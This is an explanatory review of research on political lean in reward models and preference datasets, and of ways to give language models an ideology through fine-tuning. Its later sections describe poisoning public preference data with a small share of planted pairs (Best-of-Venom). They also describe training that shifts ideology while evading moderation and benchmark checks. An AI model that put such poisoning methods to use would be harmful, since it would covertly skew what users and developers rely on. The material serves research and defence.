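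Even for HH-RLHF, the match is weak evidence that the data are neutral. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical up to the last reply, and the classifier takes at most 128 tokens, so its two inputs must often have been nearly the same. The categories also describe the topic of an exchange, not the side it takes. In one item filed under justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" Answers for and against rent caps could easily fall into the same category. Reading the items did turn up some bad choices, such as a chosen answer that went along with a request to make society "less beneficial to women", but finding a political lean requires a different test.

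### Reward models and political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models instead of the text of the datasets. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports a woman's right to choose an abortion and the right-leaning statement calls for making abortion illegal. By this measure, a reward model leans left if it scores the left-leaning statements higher on average.

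Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preference data or similar sets, all scored left-leaning statements higher. They were Cui and colleagues' UltraRM, a model from the RAFT project, and one from OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort to build an open chatbot. The larger models leaned further left, but the three also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

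Preference labels mix many aims, and any of them might have produced the lean. To isolate one, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw out false answers
- FEVER, claims about people and things taken from Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written

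For each dataset, they trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models with no earlier preference training, using five runs on different splits of the data. On average across the runs, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

Explicit political content in the factual data is an unlikely cause of the 11-in-12 result, because Fulay and colleagues removed the political items before training the models that produced it. They searched for political keywords, read the matches, and found that about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other sets touched on politics. Most of that content was neutral. SciQ had 35 items on the environment, including one that named human actions as the main cause of recent global warming. A second search with GPT-3.5 on samples of the data also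 found little.

Writing style could also explain the political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler classifier on the same factual data, using only counts of words and of two- and three-word sequences. With the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it showed a political pattern like that of the larger models, so style may well explain the lean there. With the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the larger models' scores. This rules out the simplest verbal cues there, but the classifier would miss subtler ones, such as a measured or expert tone.

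A more serious weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. When Gemma 2B, a small language model, rated them, it gave the left statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right statements only 0.65 of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements were worded as a liberal might word them, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early childhood education that fits their values. GPT-3.5 may have written the left's case better, so a reward model could favour the left statements for their quality. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them, and that their idea of left and right is largely American. Statements written by people who hold the views would make a fairer test.

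### The lean depends on the topic

To compare topics, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a statement's reward from the model, the topic and the statement's political side. Each figure below is the regression's baseline difference between right and left statements plus its adjustment for that topic. A negative figure means that left statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

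| Topic | Public reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The pattern reverses on taxation in both groups. On the death penalty, only the models trained on facts favoured the right. They also favoured the right very slightly on education and healthcare, where the public models favoured the left. Someone who tested only climate and taxation would therefore get contradictory results for the same model.

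### Why would reward models lean left?

One explanation is that the people or models that judged the pairs may have preferred left-leaning answers, or some other trait that such answers tend to have. This could explain the left lean of the public reward models, but not of the ones trained on facts, whose labels only marked statements as true or false.

Another possible explanation is that one side's claims are more often accurate on some topics, such as climate change, so a model that learns to reward accuracy will reward that side. This probably explains part of the lean at most. The lean in the public models is largest on climate change, which fits the explanation. But in the models trained on facts, where the explanation should work best, the lean on climate is close to the baseline of −0.05 and the lean on unions is more than three times as large. Many of the statements are also about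 what ought to happen, such as who should be allowed to marry, and facts can't settle those.

The lean could also come from the base model, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. Pythia may have learned in pretraining to associate left-leaning claims with the kind of writing that is usually true, and a little training on facts could then bring out that association. Evidence about base models is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models began further to the right and moved left during fine-tuning. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), by contrast, found that base models also gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though these were generally milder than those from chat models. Both findings are consistent with fine-tuning adding to the lean.

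The existing experiments can't separate these explanations, because all 12 models trained on facts came from one family. Better tests are easy to describe:

- To test the labels, have liberal and conservative judges label the same pairs, then train the same base model on each set of labels. If the lean follows the judges, labels matter.
- To test inheritance, keep the fine-tuning data fixed and change the base model, ideally to one pretrained on text with a different political balance.
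- To test accuracy, have fact-checkers from both sides pick out pairs of statements that are equally well supported. A lean that persists on those pairs needs another explanation.

Training a model to prefer the false statements would also help identify the source of the lean. If the lean reverses, the model links truth with the left, whether that link is accurate or was learned from associations in pretraining. If the lean doesn't change, it must come from something other than the factual labels.

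### Whose preferences do the labels record?

The argument that preference labels are biased depends partly on who did the labelling. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, that all its comparisons are in English, and that each prompt went to one annotator. With one label per prompt and no record of who gave it, nobody can check whether different people would have chosen differently.

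Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on earlier datasets with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first answered questions about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

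Those profiles show that the choice of raters matters. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by participants' ratings, one model fell seven places when they counted only people in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only people in Africa. They also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. When the group was 100 white Americans, the average rating across the whole population stayed about as high, but non-white participants were worse off than if a representative group had picked. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of Americans in the comparisons they saw.

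PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population. Participants had to speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that 68.5% of PRISM's raters are White, compared with 22.7% in DICES-990, a dataset of safety ratings. *PLURAL* (2026) counts nine PRISM participants from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. The background questions did not cover party or ideology, so PRISM can't directly show whether left- and right-leaning raters favour different answers.

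For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany about their politics and had them rate answers to prompts related to gender. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings did about five percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. So the choice of raters can affect how the model behaves, at least for qualities like these. The study did not measure stances on policy. Agreement within each group was also low, so the results for conservatives, for example, are averages over people who often disagreed.

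A more varied group of raters won't help much if all the answers they can choose from express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the choices of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 language models. It placed both on two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included any traditional answers.

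The researchers then tried to train models towards each of these values using PRISM's prompts and its original answers. A judge model relabelled the pairs so that the answer closer to the target value was always the preferred one. The trained models still beat the originals on that value only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. When the researchers instead had a single model write four answers representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. The models that write the answers may therefore limit the range of values in ordinary datasets more than the raters do.

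### Disagreement and unstable labels

Raters often disagree about the same answer. In the data from Ali and colleagues, they gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on a five-point scale. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a re-analysis of PRISM, found that people who all want truthfulness can mean conflicting things by it, and that people openly disagree about how human-like a model should be. Most datasets discard this information by keeping only one label per pair. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each annotator's choices separately.

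But some labels may not express a value at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same PRISM participant gave to nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Of 44 large differences on exactly repeated exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as cases where the person had no real preference and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. The second kind was more common when the content involved values. The sample is small and the classification involves judgement, but the results are a reason not to treat every label on a contested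 question as someone's settled view.

Unstable labels don't always cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, people who rated more consistently rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters annotators for reliability may therefore make the data stricter without meaning to. Neither demographics nor ideology explained much about who was inconsistent, so a developer can't fix this by recruiting a different group.

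### Do the older findings hold for newer reward models?

Newer audits suggest that the left-lean result is less simple than it looked, but they do not repeat the original test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. It converted each model's rewards for the possible answers into probabilities and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 social groups. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which one would not expect if they simply leaned left. Two of the models, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, were also in Fulay's study.

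The two results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposed statements scores higher, while Yang compared a model's spread of answers with those of different groups. A model that spreads its probability fairly evenly will most resemble a group with mixed opinions, whichever way it leans. Groups with more extreme political views matched less well, which fits this explanation, though Yang did not test it. Most of her data date from late 2024.

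Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and examined five leading ones closely. These five tended to give higher scores to answers that went against racial and religious stereotypes, but also to answers that matched stereotypes about gender and occupation. The two tendencies could cancel to nearly zero in the combined score. A single political score could hide opposite leanings on climate and taxation in the same way. Models that ranked higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, tended to do better on race and religion but not on gender, so a good benchmark score is not a reliable guide to a model's values. The study did not cover left-right political bias, and all five leading models date from 2024.

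Chat models still lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found this in all six models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though their answers moved right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. But a chat model's answers reflect its pretraining and every stage of fine-tuning, so they can't show whether its reward model also leans left. It is an open question whether today's reward models would still score the left-leaning statements higher.

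Outsiders can't examine the preference data for the most widely used models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces now produce most of it. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but not how OpenAI turns those rules into instructions for labellers, or whether labellers follow the instructions or their own values.

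## Can someone give a model an ideology on purpose this way?

Yes, several teams have openly given models an ideology, some with a few thousand preference pairs and others with only a few hundred example answers. It is less clear how much an outsider could do with a small share of the data. The size of the change is also less clear, because the usual tests of a model's politics are weak.

In the most direct demonstration, *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO to try to move two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, towards the American left or right. They took posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mainly conservative audience, and from Reddit forums classed as Democratic. A larger model, Llama3-70B, filtered the posts, wrote a question for each, and then wrote two opposed answers to each question. This gave 2,800 pairs for the right-leaning dataset and 2,300 for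 the left-leaning one.

In one right-leaning pair, the question is about the effects of President Biden's policies. Both answers open with the same seventeen words, but the chosen answer goes on to describe "devastating consequences" and the rejected one "positive consequences". Because DPO cancels what two answers share, a model can learn almost nothing from this pair except the stance. The value gap in these datasets is about as wide as it can be, while in ordinary preference datasets it is small.

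At intervals during training, the researchers asked the models for their political ideology and their opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. Llama3-8B shifted to the right when trained on the right-leaning pairs and to the left when trained on the left-leaning ones. Mistral-7B shifted to the right when trained on the right-leaning pairs. Agiza and colleagues plot the scores but do not tabulate values from before and after training, so their evidence shows the direction of the shift more clearly than its size.

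The training also changed how the models wrote. For comparison, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the social media posts (9,000 from the right, 11,000 from the left). Llama3-8B then answered a question about inflation with "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." When trained with DPO on the synthetic pairs instead, it answered in full paragraphs and argued its position. A Mistral model trained on the left-leaning posts called itself a libertarian and ended its reply with a stray "can't afford it", so rough data can damage both the prose and the intended politics. The researchers did not test mathematics, knowledge or other general abilities, so it is unknown whether the training harmed them.

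### What political questionnaires measure

The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the responses into an economic score and a social score, both from −10 to 10. Researchers often use it because it is quick and gives a position on a map, but a change in a model's position may have little to do with politics.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on neutral text shifted models' scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one strongly political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. Of the 16 combinations of model and task, political text shifted the social score significantly in 13 and neutral text in 15. Each kind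 of text shifted the economic score significantly in 11. The wording of the prompt also affected the results, and a second questionnaire, 8 Values, had similar problems. People don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, as Kamal and colleagues point out, so the scores must partly reflect something other than political views.

Forced choices add to the problem. Kamal and colleagues cite work by Röttger and others in which models' answers flipped when they had to choose one of the listed options, and changed again in open-ended replies. Suppose that, when asked about rent caps, a model has a 52% probability of answering "agree" and a 48% probability of answering "disagree". If it always gives the more probable answer, a little training that reverses the two figures will switch it from agreeing every time to disagreeing every time, although its essays on rent caps might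 hardly change.

A shift on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger when opposite datasets move the same model in opposite directions, since a general disturbance from fine-tuning would not do that. *PoliTune* shows this for Llama3-8B. Measuring how far a model has moved, though, requires looking at its open-ended answers.

### Lessons on one topic spread to others

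Chen, He and colleagues (2024) looked at open-ended answers in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. Starting from Pew Research Center survey questions, they had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, without naming the political side. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five.

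GPT-4 labelled the trained models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and each topic's score was the average of its labels. Before training, both models leaned left on most topics. Training on right-leaning answers moved them right on most topics, including ones absent from the training data, and some of these shifts approached 2, the largest possible. For example, GPT-3.5 took strongly right-leaning positions on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

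Small amounts of data were often enough to shift a model's ideology. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100 right-leaning answers about gender, it moved clearly to the right on race and the economy. It hardly moved on immigration, where it had started near neutral, but 100 left-leaning answers shifted it to about −0.7 on that topic. The model also shifted substantially when the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan answers, only about 2% of the resulting data, into the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

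These scores probably exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. In their template for generating responses, Chen and colleagues ask for one that "reflects a distinct political ideology", though they list neutral among the options. A model with a slight lean may express it much more strongly when someone asks it to take a position. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have recognised its own partisan phrasing. To check this, the researchers gave the models the Political Compass, which uses human-written statements, and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the replies. The shifts were in the same direction as in the original test.

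Training a model on gender can also shift its answers about the economy. To find out why, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained four newer Llama and Qwen models on Chen's data and compared the activity of individual neurons in left-trained and right-trained copies. About 4% of the neurons differed markedly on all six topics, and under 1% differed on only one. When the researchers copied the activity of the neurons that differed on all topics from a right-trained model into the original, its answers shifted to the political right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

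This suggests that the models represent part of the left–right division once and use it for many subjects, so training on one subject changes something the others share. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread between topics by 20% on average, with no loss on the intended topic. Since most of the spread remained, these neurons can explain only part of it.

### From partisan answers to ordinary-looking ones

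The data in these experiments would look partisan to anyone who read a sample. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) instead used supervised examples that a company might plausibly choose for itself. One dataset paired 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that favoured free markets. Another paired the same questions with left-leaning answers. The answers named no parties or politicians, were factually defensible, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

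After training on either set, GPT-4.1 shifted on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the data did not cover. On a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its average position on these subjects moved 0.19 to the right with one set and 0.17 to the left with the other. Judges from three other providers gave closely matching results. Practical data had similar effects. Sixty-two answers to business and finance questions produced about three-quarters of the rightward shift. Fifty answers about workplace policy, which tended to explain individual problems in structural terms, produced 90% of the leftward shift. Scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a check of general ability would not have detected the shift.

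The researchers also tried putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics, but training produced a larger shift on other subjects. Mixing an equal amount of generic assistant data into the training set only partly reduced the effect. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two.

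Some of the most alarming results, such as claims about race and IQ, came from leading questions and do not show what the models would usually write. On a set of opinion-survey questions scored without a judge, the average moved only from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. The scales differ, but a questionnaire can show a small change where open-ended answers show a large one. Part of the effect may be superficial. Models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose the right-hand option in questions about physical directions, which Graham and colleagues think may reflect a simple association between words.

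*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a less orderly result. Models trained to like teams from either the American South or the coasts changed their political answers, but not in a clear partisan direction, and they sometimes contradicted themselves or dodged the question. Some of the change may have been a loss of coherence. Narrow training can thus change a model's political answers without giving it an ideology, so a claim of deliberate transmission needs evidence that the answers shifted in the direction of the training data.

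### Can training aim at a precise position?

Moving a model left or right is easier than giving it one particular set of views. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to produce five positions, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right". They collected statements by American politicians, rather than relying only on model-generated answers, and placed the speakers on the scale using the bills each had sponsored or co-sponsored in Congress. They then trained separate versions of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B for each position, again with supervised fine-tuning.

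Fine-tuning worked better than instructions alone. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the Progressive-Left and Center versions were an average of 2.4 points apart when the researchers only told the models which ideology to adopt, and 7.4 points apart after fine-tuning. Neighbouring positions were still hard to separate, as the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing versions were only about one point apart, a difference that could have been chance.

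A test closer to political behaviour gave a similar result. The models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers scored them on a scale where real members of Congress average 0.11 in the Progressive-Left group and 0.25 in the Left-Wing group. The Llama-3 models fine-tuned to represent these groups scored 0.26 and 0.28 respectively. Both had learned to be on the left, but the Progressive-Left model, which was meant to be more radical, behaved like a typical Left-Wing member.

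In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) instead wanted one model that could state the views of any major Swiss party on request. Their data came from smartvote, a service that matches Swiss voters with candidates who gave similar answers to a political survey. About 85% of candidates use it, and many add comments explaining their answers. The dataset contained about 100,000 of these comments on some 200 questions. Because individual candidates wrote the comments, they show what a party's politicians say, not necessarily its official policy.

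Each prompt named a party, a language and an issue. The chosen answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same issue and in the same language by someone from another party. The same comment could therefore be chosen or rejected, depending on which party the prompt named. The training rewarded matching the view to the party, without favouring one side throughout.

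The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which teaches the model to imitate the chosen answer and steers it away from the rejected one. Early trials with DPO produced unsatisfactory text, but the researchers did not investigate why. Without this training, models tended to give much the same answer whichever party they were speaking for. When asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, ChatGPT proposed tuition vouchers even when speaking for the right-wing SVP. The trained model, speaking for the same party, replied that promoting low-achieving pupils was not the solution.

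Across many issues, the trained model's answers for different parties shared about half as many words with each other as ChatGPT's did. They were also closer to what the candidates had written, scoring 0.64 on MAUVE, a 0-to-1 measure of similarity between machine and human text, against 0.38 for supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.24 for ChatGPT without examples. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, mostly for accuracy, although it did slightly worse than its rivals when evaluators chose based on nuance. The researchers also had GPT-4o combine the parties' answers into an overview of the debate, so training that can make a model partisan can also help it present several sides.

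### Are small models easier to move?

Nearly all these experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The limited evidence suggests that larger models are more easily shifted by a few hundred partisan examples, despite their broader knowledge and additional safety training. In Chen's study, GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama-2-7B, and the researchers concluded from a separate comparison of sizes that larger models were more vulnerable. Graham and colleagues repeated their economics experiment on Gemma-3 12B and found shifts of only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, well below those of GPT-4.1.

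Prompting gives a similar result. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personas and found broader and more polarised shifts in the larger ones. A more capable model may be better at inferring what kind of person would give the answers it is given, and at answering as that person would.

But GPT-4.1 and Gemma differ in much more than size, including their earlier training and the method of fine-tuning. A persona in a prompt also isn't the same as a lasting change to a model's weights. None of these studies ran the natural test, which would be to apply DPO with the same political pairs to a small and a large model from one family. They also didn't fine-tune the strongest models of 2026, so there is no good reason to assume those models are either safe or especially vulnerable.

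### When an outsider supplies only part of the data

In the cases so far, the person who wanted the ideology controlled the whole fine-tuning run, or at least chose the mixture. Someone who contributes to a public dataset cannot choose the other pairs, the model or the training method. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a person could still make a model speak well or badly of a chosen subject, using six subjects: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell.

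The researchers added planted pairs to two public datasets. The added pairs amounted to 1% of the original 349,000 pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences data, which come from Reddit votes, and 4.6% of the original 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used the same data to fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter language model and to train a smaller reward model. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times.

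The planted pairs raised the share of comparisons in which a reward model preferred a planted answer to the original chosen one, from 22% to 88% on average with HH-RLHF and from 65% to 90% with the Reddit data. Accuracy on the original pairs stayed at about 72–73% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen nothing unusual.

Each round of training then increased the effect on the language model. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the intended mentions kept rising and appeared in at least 10% of answers after the third round. By this standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model mentioned the subject favourably in at least 95% of its answers. None of the attempts at criticism came close to that, and five ended at 3% or less. With HH-RLHF, for instance,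 only 1.9% of answers were negative about refugees.

The most successful cases would also be the easiest to notice, because a model that praises Coca Cola in reply to almost every question is plainly broken. Favourable mentions of a company or group also do not amount to an ideology. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect that similar methods could plant social biases, but they did not test this. Their experiment shows that a small share of preference pairs can control a conspicuous habit, but not whether the same share could shift a model's stance on immigration and affect its answers only when someone asks about that topic.

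The researchers considered several defences. They judged searching for the planted answers to be ineffective, because these closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. Using a smaller reward model did not prevent the attack. Keeping the reward model's data separate from the supervised fine-tuning data looked more promising. When a reward model that had never seen the planted pairs ranked the affected language model's answers, it rarely picked a planted kind of answer until most of the candidates were of that kind. This was a simulation using answers that were already written, and the researchers did not train a language model with this defence.

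Small changes to preference data can also matter when the goal isn't ideological. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) lowered a reward model's safety score by altering a small share of its pairs, with little effect on its score for ordinary chat. Chen's 2% is in the same general range, although those were supervised examples. Altering a small percentage can be harder than it sounds, since 1% of the Reddit data was 3,500 pairs. But developers reuse public datasets for years, as they have with UltraFeedback, so a contributor to one might affect many models.

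### Where customisation becomes manipulation

A political party could use political preference pairs to build a chatbot that openly argues for its programme. Someone else could slip the same pairs into a dataset that others believe is neutral. Since the pairs and the training may be identical, any distinction between these two uses has to depend on what people know and have agreed to.

One view is that giving a model an ideology on purpose is acceptable if it is disclosed. Stammbach and colleagues suggest that if a model has a political leaning, its provider should be fully open about it or let the user control it. Newspapers and think tanks also take sides, and readers who know this can allow for it. A ban on political customisation would leave everyone with the leanings of the standard models. When Stammbach and colleagues had ChatGPT take the Swiss smartvote survey, its answers were closest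 to those of candidates from the Green Liberal Party. A Swiss conservative who trains a model to get one with other views is hardly manipulating anyone.

Others may reasonably think that disclosure is too weak a test. A notice on a website is lost when someone copies the model's answers into an article or uses them to train another model. A chatbot may also influence people who know its politics. And developers can only disclose what they know. A firm that trains a model on its workplace policies could describe those policies honestly without knowing that the model's views on criminal justice had moved as well. On this view, the line should depend on how the model affects people who never chose its ideology, and developers should have to test for those effects.

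A stricter position is that general-purpose models should aim for impartiality, either by declining to express political views or by setting out several. Stammbach and colleagues list both as options. But it is hard to define what counts as impartial. Graham and colleagues made a "balanced" economics dataset as a control, and it moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Either the dataset leaned right or the original model leaned left, and the experiment doesn't show which.

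Disclosure separates the Swiss project from the hypothetical attacker in *Best-of-Venom*, who succeeds only if nobody knows about the attack. It is a less useful test for the firm with the workplace policies, which hides nothing and still misleads its users. In such cases, developers need to test the model on subjects outside the training data as well as state their purpose.

Research teams differed in how much they released. Agiza and colleagues published their code and political datasets, and Paschalides and colleagues released their trained models too. Chen and colleagues published only the questions and withheld the partisan answers, to avoid helping anyone who wanted to bias a model. Graham and colleagues released their training data but not the trained models, judging that the benefit to safety research outweighed the remaining risk of misuse.

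## How far do preference pairs move a model's values?

Before preference training, a model has already learned from a large amount of text and imitated many thousands of example answers. Its stance on an issue such as immigration may come more from those stages than from any preference pair. In the experiments so far, popular preference datasets mostly changed stances modestly, while pairs whose two answers were written to disagree changed them a great deal, in one case with fewer than 10,000 prompts. The training method and the model's starting point also affected how much stances changed.

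### What supervised fine-tuning has already set

Bhatia and colleagues tracked stances throughout training, not just in the finished model. They took prompts that people had written for PRISM, had GPT-4o reword the statements as questions, and kept 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

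Researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, training each model on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca. Of the items closest in meaning to the test questions, 62.8% were neutral in WildChat and 61.9% were supportive in Alpaca. The models shifted toward the stance most common in their data. WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.73 on abortion and 0.38 on immigration. Alpaca hardly changed that model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration, but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15. On WildChat, stances usually came close to their highest or lowest point within the first tenth of training.

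Some of this is a change in the model's style of answering. After training on WildChat, the Llama model answered a question about legal abortion by saying it had no personal opinion and then listing the arguments on each side. Bhatia and colleagues trace this habit to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of WildChat's answers. The stance measure counts such a reply as neutral, even if the model would take a side when pressed.

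### Ordinary pairs and opposed pairs

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on about 61,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13 under DPO, SimPO or PPO, compared with 0.73 under SFT. They conclude that popular preference datasets do little to change the values that SFT has set.

In the paper's own figures for climate change, however, preference training moved the model about as far as SFT had. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, while SFT on WildChat had raised neutrality by 0.25.

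To measure the value gap, their explanation for these generally small changes, they classify both answers in a pair and take the distance between the two sets of stance probabilities:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p_s^{\text{chosen}} - p_s^{\text{rejected}}\big)^2}$$

Here $s$ runs over support, neutral and oppose. If the chosen answer about rent caps scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rejected one scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.14. If one answer certainly supports the cap and the other certainly opposes it, the distance is 1.41, the largest possible. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most of the examined pairs had distances close to zero.

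To test whether the gap was the cause, the researchers took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets. For each prompt, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers labeled every supporting answer as chosen in one version of the data and every opposing answer as chosen in the other. Both versions contained the same text, so any difference between the resulting models had to come from the labels.

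The table shows how much the probability of the favoured stance changed, averaged over the 11 topics in the paper's full results. Both models had gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Llama 3 3B, support favoured | Llama 3 3B, opposition favoured | Qwen 3 4B, support favoured | Qwen 3 4B, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
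| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

With DPO, a few thousand opposed pairs moved the model's values in a way that 61,000 ordinary pairs had not. On immigration, the Llama model's support rose by 0.53 with one set of labels, and its opposition rose by 0.46 with the other. (The paper's main text describes the 0.46 as a change in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06.) The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than about 1.5 points, so anyone checking only the usual benchmarks would have missed the shift.

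Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strongly reinforces stances a model already takes and only partly shifts it towards ones it seldom takes. The Qwen averages fit this, but the Llama averages don't. On abortion, the Llama model's opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have gone from at most 10% after SFT, when it was rare, to at least 90%. The labels had much less effect on racism, where the Llama model's support fell by 0.07 even though the chosen answers came from a model told to support it.

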